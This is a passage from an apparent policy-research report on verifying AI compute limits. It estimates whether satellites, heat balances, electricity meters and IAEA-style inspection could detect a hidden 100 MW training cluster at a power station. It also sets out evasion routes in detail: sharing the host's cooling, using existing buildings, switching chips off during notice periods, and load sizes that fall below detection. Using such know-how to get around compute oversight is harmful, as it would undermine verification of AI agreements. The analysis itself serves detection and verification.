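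For the Brookhaven result, the Carnegie Endowment obtained one image with the reactor running and another with it off. Newer sensors would probably improve on the two results in the middle of the table. Zhang and von Hippel expected Landsat 7 and ASTER, a thermal instrument launched in 1999, to detect a plant like Lanzhou in most conditions. But Lanzhou and Brookhaven are the cases nearest in size to a 100 MW cluster, and neither produced a clear detection.

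#### Hot roofs

Portsmouth's three main buildings covered about 36 hectares, so each filled several Landsat 5 pixels. The uranium gas had to stay above about 70 °C, the compressors stood on the upper floor, and fans pushed the hot air out through the roof. The roofs stand out clearly in a Landsat 5 image from March 1994. They are fainter in one from February 1991, probably because of a brisk wind. The plant was running at the time, as the vapour from its cooling towers shows.

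Zhang and von Hippel estimate that a wind of 6 metres a second removes heat from a roof about three times as fast as still air. On a freezing day, a roof with 10 centimetres of insulation and air at 70 °C below it would be about 3 °C warmer than its surroundings in still air and 1 °C warmer in the wind.

A computer hall is much cooler inside. With the hall at 30 °C, the same roof would be 1.3 °C warmer in still air and 0.4 °C warmer in the wind, about the same as the roof of any heated warehouse. The hall that Koopmanschap and Barten describe for 10,000 H100-equivalents covers only a fifth of a Landsat 8 pixel, so it would warm the pixel by at most about 0.3 °C. The hall's heat leaves through the cooling equipment, and very little passes through the roof.

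#### Vapour plumes

The vapour plume from a large cooling tower is easier to see. It appears white in one-metre photographs, and thermal images show it at night or against snow. Thermal sensors detect the plume's droplets, because air absorbs most of the radiation from the invisible vapour. When a commercial satellite photographed Lanzhou in February 2000, the enrichment plant's 16 cooling cells had no plumes, so Zhang and von Hippel concluded that the plant was not running. A coal-fired plant in the same picture did have plumes. They could draw their conclusion only because the enrichment plant had its own cooling towers and did not share the coal plant's.

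The length of a cooling tower's visible plume is a poor measure of the heat the tower releases. Zhang and von Hippel calculated plume lengths for a tower with a fixed cooling load on a 20 °C day. In damp air, the plume was 50 metres long in turbulent conditions and 500 metres long in calm, stable ones. In drier air, the lengths were 20 and 200 metres. Weather alone changed the length 25-fold, while a 100 MW cluster would add 5% to the heat load of a large reactor's towers.

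#### Warm water

Thermal images of Lake Kyzyltash in the Urals show that a plume can reveal that a site is running without indicating how much heat it gives off. Reactors at the Ozersk weapons complex discharged into the lake. In August 1987 the plume was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake. Russia reportedly shut all five plutonium reactors there by the end of 1990, yet in May 1993 the plume was larger and up to 15 °C warmer. Zhang and von Hippel attribute the later plume to reactors that made tritium. An analyst could have correctly told from the images that the site was still operating, but judging its output by the plume's size would have led them to conclude that output had grown. The two images were also taken in different seasons.

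Large rivers also limit detection. A discharge that carries 1,000 MW of heat and is 15 °C warmer than the river has a flow of 16 cubic metres a second. Once it has mixed with about 1,200 cubic metres of river water a second, the difference falls to 0.2 °C, the smallest that ASTER could detect. The Yenisei in Siberia carries several times that flow, so even reactors with a combined 6,000 MW might not have shown up if their heat had mixed completely with the river.

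Zhang and von Hippel add that a 30 MW reactor, which could make enough plutonium for one bomb a year, could be concealed on many rivers. That reactor gives off as much heat as 30,000 H100s. By the same calculation, a 100 MW cluster would warm the water by less than 0.2 °C once its heat had mixed with 120 cubic metres a second, about two and a half times the cooling flow of the reactor in the worked example.

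A diffusion plant takes two or three months to reach steady production of weapon-grade uranium, so a satellite that passes every few days will not miss it. But a hundred thousand H100s could pass the proposed training limit in under three hours. A satellite pass is unlikely to coincide with a particular training run, so an analyst would have to look for the cluster itself over months. Zhang and von Hippel concluded that satellites could supplement on-site inspection but not replace it, even for plants that gave off ten times as much heat as a 100 MW cluster.

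### Counting the coolers of a data center

For data centers, ordinary photographs have been more useful than thermal images. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the equipment that removes its heat. According to its *Methodology*, analysts use satellite images to identify the type of cooling and count the units and fans. A model then calculates the cooling capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of each unit. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says the actual capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on the fan speed.

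Epoch AI narrows the range with permits, company statements and hardware specifications. Its entry for *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the site has 237 MW of computing equipment and 199,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, the cooling model, regulatory filings and chip availability. A verifier who suspects a hidden site would have no filings, or filings that describe something else. Images also show how much cooling is installed, which may be more than the operator uses.

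The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example of how precise power estimates are. Epoch AI's model estimated about 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, while the published figure was 300 MW. Images need pixels of 50 centimetres or less to show the cooling equipment, and less than 30 centimetres to show the small fans on air-cooled chillers. According to the Federation's analysis, photographs are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch or judging whether a finished one is running.

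Construction can be hard to disguise. Epoch AI uses free, frequent images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites to detect land clearing and new buildings. According to the Federation's analysis, a photograph taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of racks will stand. At Colossus, an aircraft photographed 35 gas turbines when the permits covered only 15. An inspector could search past images of a host plant for such changes, but a data center installed inside an existing turbine hall or warehouse would not show them.

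Joshua Clymer's classifier automatically searches satellite images for data centers. The 10 MW figure cited earlier comes from this classifier and is based on data centers with their own cooling plant. A classifier that relies on rows of coolers beside a large building would find the same pattern at many power stations and refineries, and would miss a cluster without coolers.

#### A thermal image of a Bitcoin mine

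In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal image of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The image has 3.5-metre pixels, about 800 of which cover the same ground as one Landsat 8 pixel, so individual pieces of equipment are visible. Warm chillers, transformers and electrical yards indicate which parts of the site were active and which were idle. SatVu did not estimate the site's power in megawatts.

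SatVu didn't name the mine, but the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* suggests that it may be Riot Platforms' mine, which uses 700 MW. The image probably dates from 2023, before HotSat-1 failed. It shows that a sharp thermal camera can distinguish a running site from an idle one, which a photograph often can't. But this site's location and purpose were already public, and its load was seven times that of a 100 MW cluster.

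#### Warmer land around data centers

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) compares thousands of data center sites before and after they opened, using satellite measurements of land temperature on a 500-metre grid. It reports that the land was about 2 °C warmer on average after opening, and that the warming was still 1 °C 4.5 kilometres away. If this result holds up, it would make hidden data centers much easier to find.

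The computers' heat is unlikely to explain this. Spread over a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometres, or 64 square kilometres, 100 MW comes to 1.6 watts per square metre. If the ground loses heat as readily as a roof does in a light wind, based on Zhang and von Hippel's figures, that warms it by less than 0.1 °C. Replacing fields with roofs and asphalt also raises the land temperatures that satellites measure, and many of the sites probably got new roads and neighbouring buildings at the same time. An inspector should not expect a cluster to warm the surrounding countryside measurably.

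### When the host does the cooling

A cluster that uses its host's cooling system needs little or no cooling equipment of its own, and most of the signs described above depend on that equipment.

| Sign | Stand-alone cluster | Cluster cooled by its host |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers, chillers and fans | Visible, and give a rough estimate of capacity | Absent, or part of the host's own plant |
| Vapour plume | Visible in cool or damp weather | Merges with the host's plume |
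| Warm water | Its own outfall, if it has one | Slightly warmer water at the host's outfall |
| Warm roof | Weak, like a heated warehouse | Also weak, among other warm buildings |
| Warm transformers | Visible in sharp thermal images | Also visible, but among the host's own |
| New building, cables or pipes | Visible during construction | Visible, unless the cluster uses an existing building |

Transformers may be the most useful remaining sign. They typically lose a little under 1% of the power they carry, so those feeding a 100 MW cluster give off up to about 1 MW from a small area. In normal operation they would look like the rest of the station's equipment. During an outage, the transformers that carry the generator's output should cool down, while those supplying the cluster would stay warm if it kept running. The station also feeds its own pumps and maintenance equipment through transformers,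 so an inspector would need to know which ones those were. Landsat 8 could not tell individual transformers apart, but a sensor like HotSat-1's might.

The outfall signal is harder to use. At the reactor in the worked example, a 100 MW cluster warms the discharge by 0.5 °C, several times the smallest difference Landsat 8 can detect. But many discharge channels are narrower than the satellite's 100-metre pixels, so a pixel there would mix water with bank, and the images don't measure flow. Comparing many images of the same outfall would reduce random errors, but the result would still depend on the operator's flow records.

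### Carbon dioxide as a check on fuel

Analysts can also use satellites to estimate how much fuel a coal or gas station burns. Instruments such as NASA's OCO-2 measure the carbon dioxide in the column of air below them, and an analyst multiplies the excess in a station's plume by the wind speed to get the emissions. A 10% error in the wind speed therefore causes a 10% error in the result. The estimates in *Quantifying CO2 Emissions From Individual Power Plants From Space* (Nassar et al., 2017) differed from the reported daily emissions at selected American coal plants by 1% to 17%.

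If a coal station that exports 1,000 MW burned 10% more fuel to supply a 100 MW cluster while keeping its exports steady, its emissions would rise from about 24,000 to 26,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day. The best readings, with an error of 1% (equivalent to 10 MW of electricity), could detect the cluster, but the worst, with an error of 17% (about 170 MW), could not.

Usable readings are also rare, because OCO-2 observes a strip only about 10 kilometres wide and has to cross the plume under a clear sky. Still, the host state does not control the instrument, so a verifier could use the readings to check whether a station's published fuel figures were broadly true before relying on them for a heat balance.

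If the coal station instead kept its fuel use constant and diverted 100 MW of its exports to the cluster, the satellite would detect no change in the station's emissions. A reactor emits no carbon dioxide from its fuel, so carbon dioxide from a nuclear site could indicate that a cluster there had its own gas turbines. Turbines supplying 100 MW emit roughly 1,300 tonnes a day, about a twentieth of the coal station's emissions and probably too little for OCO-2 to measure reliably.

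## What inspectors could measure on site, and how small a load they would find

Inspectors who can enter a host plant can put their own thermometers in the water and their own meters on the cables instead of relying on the operator's figures or on satellites. The smallest cluster they could find then depends on how accurate those instruments are. At the reactor in the worked example, a full heat balance would reveal a cluster of roughly 100 to 200 MW, while electricity meters could reveal one of about 10 MW under a demanding condition.

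### Measuring the reactor's heat

Operators measure a reactor's heat more accurately than anything else in the heat balance. In a pressurised-water reactor, pumps send feedwater into steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils it. To calculate the reactor's heat, operators multiply the feedwater flow by the energy each kilogram gains between entering as water and leaving as steam, then make small corrections, for example for heat that the main coolant pumps add.

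The flow is the hardest part to measure. An ultrasonic meter sends pulses of sound diagonally across the pipe, both with and against the current, and the difference in their travel times gives the water's speed. Boman (2007), in *Davis-Besse Heat Balance Uncertainty*, calculated that such a meter at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio would measure the feedwater flow to 0.29% and the reactor's heat to 0.369%. Laboratory tests had given 0.26% for the flow, but the manufacturer raised the figure after a change of transducers, the parts that send and receive the sound. So an inspector can't assume the same accuracy at a plant whose meter nobody has tested.

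Operators pay for this accuracy because it lets them sell more electricity. American operators traditionally kept a 2% allowance for errors in measuring power, and one who proves a smaller error can run the reactor at higher power. Boman's result would allow 1.63% more power, or 49 MW thermal at the example reactor.

These instruments belong to the operator, but inspectors could bring their own flow meter. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes a model that bolts onto the outside of the pipe. Westinghouse and a partner submitted it to the NRC in 1999, and the NRC found it accurate enough at the time to justify an allowance smaller than 2%. It was about as accurate as older meters built into the pipe. Inspectors would still need the temperature and pressure of the steam.

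Inspectors could also measure a reactor's power without using its water. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, wanted a way to confirm the power that station operators declared. *A New Instrument for the Confirmation of Declared Power Histories* (Dowdy, Robba and colleagues, 1979) describes a portable monitor built for this at Los Alamos. It counts the neutrons that leak through the reactor's shielding, whose number rises and falls with the reactor's power. The team had considered measuring steam flow or the electricity supplied to the grid, but judged each "either too indirect or too easily defeated".

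In tests at two power stations, the prototype's readings differed from the operators' records by an average of 0.5% over about 100 hours at one station, but by 4.7% over a month at the same station and about 4% at the other. At the example reactor, a 4.7% error is 141 MW thermal. Some of the difference arose because the fuel burns unevenly, which can make the leakage rise gradually while the power stays constant. The monitor was calibrated to the power level the operator declared that day, so it could show later changes in power but could not confirm the original level. The operator's own instruments are several times more accurate, so an inspector has to choose between their precision and the monitor's independence, or use the monitor to check the operator's figures for gross falsification.

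### Measuring the cooling water

The example reactor's cooling water would fill four pipes, each 2.5 metres across, at a speed of 2.4 metres a second. This flow is much harder to measure than the flow of feedwater, which runs in narrower pipes that operators have good reason to equip with expensive meters. Inspectors could measure the cooling water flow with ultrasonic meters or dye, or work it out from the pumps' characteristics.

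Ultrasonic meters work in both large and small pipes. They need a long straight section of pipe upstream, because a bend makes the water swirl, and the measured speed then differs from the average. Power stations often have little straight pipe between the pumps and the condenser, and each of the four pipes would need its own meter.

With dye dilution, inspectors feed a harmless fluorescent dye into the water at a known rate and measure its concentration downstream, after it has mixed:

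flow = dye added per second ÷ dye concentration

If inspectors add half a gram of dye a second to a discharge of 47.8 cubic metres a second, the dye's concentration will be 10.5 micrograms per litre. A concentration of 10.0 micrograms per litre would mean a flow of 50 cubic metres a second. The extra 2.2 cubic metres a second is about what a 100 MW cluster would add if it pumped its own water into the discharge. The test would detect this only if the samples came from below the point where the two streams mixed. It works for pipes of any shape and inspectors can bring all the equipment, but it lasts only a few hours.

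Inspectors can measure the pressure on either side of a pump and read the flow off its pump curve, the manufacturer's graph of how much water the pump moves against a given pressure. Worn blades shift the curve, and the method misses water that the station's own pumps did not move.

A reasonable allowance for error is 2% for a careful dye test or a well-placed ultrasonic meter and 5% for a pump curve. These are estimates, and some stations would have larger errors. In the United States, the NRC told operators in 1989 to verify the flow in their service water systems, which cool pumps and other equipment outside the condenser. According to a guideline on flow meters from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, NRC inspectors later found weaknesses in how plants tested their pumps, checked their heat exchangers and balanced the flows. Safety equipment depends on that water,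 so operators had more reason to measure it well than the water in the main discharge.

Thermometers are better documented. *Managing Systematic Errors in the NBSR Thermal Power Determination* (2017) covers an upgrade at a research reactor run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The new sensors and their electronics have an expected error of about 0.2 °F (0.11 °C). The reactor's heat passes from one water circuit to another, so measurements on both circuits should give the same power. They differed until the engineers found and corrected systematic errors in the instruments. Since this happened at a small, well-equipped reactor, inspectors should expect similar discrepancies at a power station.

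Temperature is also harder to measure accurately at an outfall than in a clean pipe. The water may be warmer on one side of the channel than on the other, and weed and silt collect on the sensor. An error of 0.11 °C is therefore close to the best inspectors could hope for, and they would need several thermometers across the channel to achieve it.

### An error budget for the heat balance

To find a cluster from its heat, inspectors can calculate how much electricity the site is turning into heat:

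L = H − (F − G) − U

The cluster's load is L = H − (F − G) − U, where H is the heat in the water, F the reactor's heat, G the generator's output and U the station's own use of electricity. F − G is the heat that never became electricity, so any further heat in the water must come from electricity used on the site, by the station's equipment or by something else. In the worked example, H is 2,000 MW, F is 3,000 MW and G is 1,050 MW, which leaves 50 MW of heat from electricity, equal to the station's own use. A 100 MW cluster raises H to 2,100 MW and L to 100 MW. Because the formula uses the generator's output instead of the exports, it gives the same answer whether the cluster's electricity comes from the host or from outside.

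Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest error mostly determines the total. The table starts with round-number assumptions, then replaces them with published figures where these exist.

| Quantity | Assumed error | Effect | Revised error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor heat | 0.5% | 15 MW | 0.369%, from Boman | 11 MW |
| Generator output | 0.3% | 3 MW | 0.3%, still assumed | 3 MW |
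| Water flow | 5% | 100 MW | 5%, still assumed | 100 MW |
| Temperature rise | 0.2 °C | 40 MW | 0.16 °C, for two thermometers good to 0.11 °C each | 31 MW |
| Combined | | 109 MW | | 105 MW |
| Cluster that stands out at two standard deviations | | about 220 MW | | about 210 MW |

Better figures for the reactor and the thermometers hardly change the result, because nearly all the error comes from the water flow. The next table varies the flow error and keeps the other errors the same.

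| Error in water flow | Smallest cluster, assumed errors | Smallest cluster, revised errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 220 MW | 210 MW |
| 2% | 120 MW | 105 MW |
| 1% | 95 MW | 80 MW |
| None | 85 MW | 65 MW |

Inspectors would miss a cluster of 65,000 H100s even with a perfect flow measurement, because the remaining error, mostly from the thermometers, would still be too large. These figures assume that each published error is one standard deviation. If Boman's figure and the thermometer figure are two standard deviations, as such figures often are, the smallest detectable cluster with a 2% flow error falls from 105 MW to about 87 MW.

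A threshold of two standard deviations is also lenient. About two in every hundred plants with no hidden cluster would exceed it by chance, and inspectors would miss a cluster exactly at the threshold half the time. With the same threshold, they would catch 98% of clusters twice that size.

The budget leaves out heat that escapes from the reactor and turbine without reaching the water. Delgado's allowance for these losses is about 170 MW at a station of this size. If inspectors knew the losses only to within 20%, the smallest detectable cluster in the 2% row would grow from 105 MW to about 125 MW.

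Averaging repeated measurements does not help much. The error in Davis-Besse's feedwater flow, for instance, is almost entirely systematic. But a systematic error cancels when inspectors compare a permanent instrument's readings with its earlier ones. If readings were repeatable to 0.5% for the flow meter, 0.02 °C for the thermometers and 0.1% for the reactor figure, inspectors could detect a new cluster of about 25 MW. The three repeatability figures are guesses. A cluster that was running before the instruments were installed would be part of the baseline.

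#### Thermometers on either side of the cluster

Inspectors can avoid most of the flow error by comparing the water temperature at the condenser outlet with that at the outfall. A 100 MW cluster releasing its heat between those points would warm the water by 0.5 °C. A 5% error in flow would change the estimate of the cluster's load by only 5 MW, because the error applies to the 100 MW and not to the whole 2,000 MW.

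If each thermometer is accurate to 0.11 °C, the error in the temperature difference is equivalent to 31 MW of heat, so inspectors could detect a cluster of about 63 MW. They could reduce the error by first putting both thermometers in the same tank of water and correcting for any difference in their readings. If that left an error of 0.02 °C in the temperature difference, they could in theory detect a cluster of about 8 MW.

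Inspectors would not reach that figure in practice. Water leaves a condenser in streams of slightly different temperature, and if they have not mixed, a thermometer's reading can differ from the average by several tenths of a degree. The discharge also includes the station's service water, which can easily carry more than 10 MW of heat from the generator's coolers and other equipment, so inspectors would have to measure that stream separately. They would also need a second pair of thermometers between the open river and the condenser inlet, in case the cluster's heat entered the water there.

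### What electricity meters could reveal

If the host supplies the cluster, inspectors can skip the water and measure electricity:

L = G − U − E

E is the power the station exports. The best commercial meters have errors of about 0.2%, and the transformers that scale down the current and voltage for the meter add a similar amount, so a combined error of 0.3% is a reasonable assumption for a good installation. The generator reading is then uncertain by about 3.2 MW and the export reading by 3 MW. The smallest cluster inspectors could detect depends on how well they know the station's own use of 50 MW.

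| Error in the station's own use | Effect | Smallest cluster at two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 MW | 10 MW |
| 10% | 5 MW | 13 MW |
| 20% | 10 MW | 22 MW |
| 50% | 25 MW | 51 MW |

This check is about ten times as sensitive as the heat balance with a 2% flow error. It can detect smaller loads at smaller stations, because the errors in megawatts shrink with the size of the generator. With the same percentage errors, a cluster of about 1 MW would be detectable at a 107 MW unit like Greenidge's.

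Inspectors need to know the station's own use from something other than the gap between generation and exports, since a cluster would be part of that gap. A meter on the transformer that feeds the station's equipment is not enough, because a cluster might draw its power through the same transformer. Inspectors have to add up the power used by the equipment itself, and a few large motors account for much of the total. Boman's calculation allows about 6.2 MW for each of Davis-Besse's four main coolant pumps, or 25 MW together, which is half the own use assumed here. The pumps for feedwater and cooling water would account for much of the rest. Inspectors could meter each of these motors, then estimate the use by lighting, ventilation and small pumps.

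To reach 5%, inspectors would have to account for all but 2.5 MW. That is feasible at a reactor, where the same motors run at nearly constant load for months. It is harder at a coal station, which also runs mills, fans and exhaust-cleaning equipment, because their load varies with output and coal quality.

The generator meter must be ahead of any branch in the cable, and every line that leaves the switchyard must have an export meter. If one line has no meter, the calculated load will be too high by the power that line carries. The calculation will not include a cluster whose outside power bypasses the switchyard.

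### Thermal power monitors at research reactors

International inspectors already use heat to check what a site is doing. Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes, but they can also make plutonium, and more powerful reactors can make more of it. The IAEA has installed advanced thermohydraulic power monitors at some research reactors to check their declared power.

The IAEA's handbook of inspection equipment describes how inspectors can check a reactor's energy output. Sensors record the temperature and flow of the water in the reactor's primary cooling loop. A computer calculates the power from these readings, using the same formula as for an outfall (Q = mcΔT), and adds up the energy produced over time. Inspectors compare the total with the operator's records. The handbook notes that this method does not depend on radiation, which changes whenever the operator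 rearranges the core.

The IAEA owns and controls the instruments. *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors* (Reid, Anzelon and Budlong-Sylvester, 2016), a study from three American national laboratories, describes them as thermocouples, a type of electrical thermometer, and acoustic flow meters, with tamper-evident seals on the cabinets. The instruments can also send their readings to the IAEA automatically. Remote monitoring lets inspectors adjust how often they visit, according to *Verifying the Research* (2019), an article in the IAEA's bulletin.

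The IAEA applies safeguards to more than 150 research reactors and similar installations, but Reid and colleagues say only a limited number of high-power ones have such a monitor. *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities* (Curtis, Gitau and colleagues, 2013) gives the usual threshold as 25 MW thermal, the power at which a reactor could make enough plutonium for one bomb in a year. Some smaller reactors have no cooling loop to which the IAEA could fit a monitor.

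No accuracy figure for the monitors seems to be public, but the IAEA does not need them to be very accurate. At a 25 MW reactor, a 5% error corresponds to a twentieth of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year. At the example power reactor, 5% of the waste heat equals the heat from an entire 100 MW cluster. A 25 MW reactor also needs much less cooling water than a power station. If the water warms by 10 °C, the flow is only 0.6 cubic metres a second, which fits in one modest pipe. The loop is closed, so inspectors know that all the water passes their sensors. The monitors are therefore a good precedent for inspectors owning instruments inside someone else's plant, but weak evidence that such instruments could detect a small extra load at a power station.

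One of Dowdy and colleagues' tests ended after about 100 hours because the power socket at the station was dead and the batteries ran down. The final version of the instrument had a battery for about 18 hours and recorded each interruption. Inspectors would also have to ask whether an interruption in an outfall record was an accident, so they would want a second instrument with a separate power supply. The IAEA similarly often uses two devices that cannot fail for the same reason to monitor nuclear material that is hard to reach.

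### Checking the plant against its plans

Inspectors can also look for the equipment a cluster needs. The IAEA does something similar at nuclear facilities, called design information verification. States with a comprehensive safeguards agreement have to submit preliminary plans as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. An IAEA guide for reactor designers describes inspectors photographing the moulds for concrete before builders fill them, and later walking through the plant with detailed plans to look for anything the plans omit. They also check the maximum capacity of the equipment. According to Reid and colleagues, the state has to update the plans after relevant changes, including increases in the plant's ability to remove heat.

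At a host plant, inspectors would follow the pipes, cables and transformers. The table gives approximate sizes for a cluster's connections, assuming its cooling water warms by 10 °C and flows at 2 metres a second.

| Connection | 10 MW cluster | 100 MW cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling water | 0.24 m³/s | 2.4 m³/s |
| Diameter of supply and return pipes | 0.4 m | 1.2 m |
| Current at 33,000 volts | 175 amperes | 1,750 amperes |
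| Transformers of 2.5 MW each, to reach the voltage servers use | 4 | 40 |

Forty transformers missing from the site plan would be hard to explain, but four would not look unusual at a power station, and neither would a pipe 40 centimetres wide. Inspectors would therefore have to trace where each one leads. They could put a current sensor around a load's supply cable. A sensor with an error of 1% would measure a 10 MW load to within 0.1 MW, a hundred times better than the best result from a heat balance. The smallest load they could detect would then depend on whether they had found every cable. A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws 1 MW, about as much as one large pump, and inspectors would find it only if they asked what its cable was for.

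Existing plants are harder to check than new ones, because no inspector saw what was laid under the concrete. Old drawings are often out of date, so many differences between the drawings and the plant would be innocent. Inspectors would have to spend time sorting these out before they could use the drawings as a baseline. After that, each new pipe or transformer would need an explanation.

Reid and colleagues report that some states' declarations of research reactor sites to the IAEA omitted hot cells, the shielded rooms in which technicians can extract plutonium from used fuel, on the grounds that nobody intended to process nuclear material in them. The owner of a power station could likewise leave out a warehouse, arguing that it has nothing to do with generating electricity. An agreement would avoid that argument by defining the site to include every building that shares the plant's water,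 power supply or fence.

### The access an agreement would have to grant

The treaty text by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors entry to facilities with declared chips. A host plant has no declared chips, so an agreement would need a separate right to enter such industrial sites. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace verification technology that does not exist yet, and that inspectors could start visiting data centers immediately. They also expect monitoring to be politically difficult because of the access it requires, and a power station is more sensitive than most data centers.

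To make the measurements above, inspectors would need to install thermometers and flow meters at the intake and the outfall, put electricity meters on the generator and every outgoing line, and see records of the station's own power use. To find a cluster running on power from outside the station, they would also need the plans and the right to follow cables and pipes into buildings.

How much notice inspectors give matters as much as which places they may visit. Curtis and colleagues explain that the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice of an ordinary inspection and a week's notice of a visit to check a plant's design. Inspectors may wait longer on arrival for an escort or safety training. An operator can switch chips off within minutes, and the heat leaves the pipes soon afterwards, so a temperature reading on the day of the visit would be of little use. Pipes and transformers take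 much longer to remove. Instruments that record continuously would cover the notice period, and the IAEA's rules also allow some unannounced inspections.

Reid and colleagues recommend that operators of research reactors send daily declarations to a system they call a mailbox. Only the IAEA can open the mailbox, and the operator cannot change an entry afterwards. A host plant could declare its generator output, exports, own use and planned outages the same way, before its operator knew which day inspectors would visit. Even if nobody checked most of the entries, the operator would have to keep several sets of figures consistent with the grid company's meters, without knowing which ones inspectors would compare.

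Inspectors could also learn from people who work at the plant. Baker and colleagues propose interviews and protected whistleblowing as verification methods. They consider both relatively simple, but how well they work depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. An electrician who connected 40 transformers at a power station could tell inspectors more than temperature readings would. The right to interview staff in private would cost little compared with new instruments.

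### Objections from operators and states

Operators would object to the cost and disruption. Curtis and colleagues found that continuous monitoring would probably be too expensive for the smaller nuclear facilities they studied. According to the IAEA's guide for designers, IAEA safeguards can cost as little as 0.1% of a nuclear power plant's capital cost if designers allow for them early, but significantly more if they are fitted later. Most possible hosts already exist, so monitoring equipment would have to be added to existing sites. An agreement could limit the expense by putting electricity meters at all large stations and measuring water only at a random sample of sites and at those where other evidence had raised suspicion.

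Safety staff would worry about foreign equipment connected to a reactor. Clamp-on flow meters and current sensors fit around pipes and cables and need no connection to the control system. They can still fall off or catch fire, and someone has to install them beside important equipment, so the regulator would have to approve each type. Where inspectors and operators share an instrument, each side needs proof that the other has not altered the signal. The IAEA uses authentication measures for this purpose on some operator-owned systems.

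A power company would also object that its hourly output and repair schedule are commercial secrets. Competitors could use them to predict when the station will be short of electricity to sell. Much of this information is already public in the United States and Europe, but in China it mostly is not. Inspectors could reduce the problem by asking for less data. The IAEA has a monitor for centrifuge uranium enrichment plants that reports only whether the gas in the pipes is within the permitted enrichment. An instrument at a host plant could likewise keep the generator and export readings in a sealed box and report only whether the unexplained load was above 10 MW. Both sides would have to examine the box and its software before trusting it.

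The objection from states is harder to answer. Detailed plans of power stations and their grid connections would help an enemy choose targets, and a state might reasonably suspect that some inspectors worked for an intelligence service. Baker and colleagues, who studied monitoring devices in data centers, warn that verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They propose vetting the sensors extensively, limiting the scope to thousands of chips or more, and requiring several parties to approve before anyone acts on a finding. At a host plant, inspectors could consult the plans on site without taking copies, but they could still remember the layout of a switchyard. States have accepted comparable risks at nuclear sites, but those sites are relatively few and already under special protection, whereas USGS's water study alone covers more than a thousand American power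 plants.

A state could also refuse entry for reasons unrelated to chips, for instance because a station supplies a military base. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Such a rule would be easier to defend if the state could offer an alternative, such as sealed meters on the lines into the restricted area. If those meters showed that the area drew 3 MW, inspectors would know without going inside that it could not contain a cluster of 10,000 H100s running on grid power.
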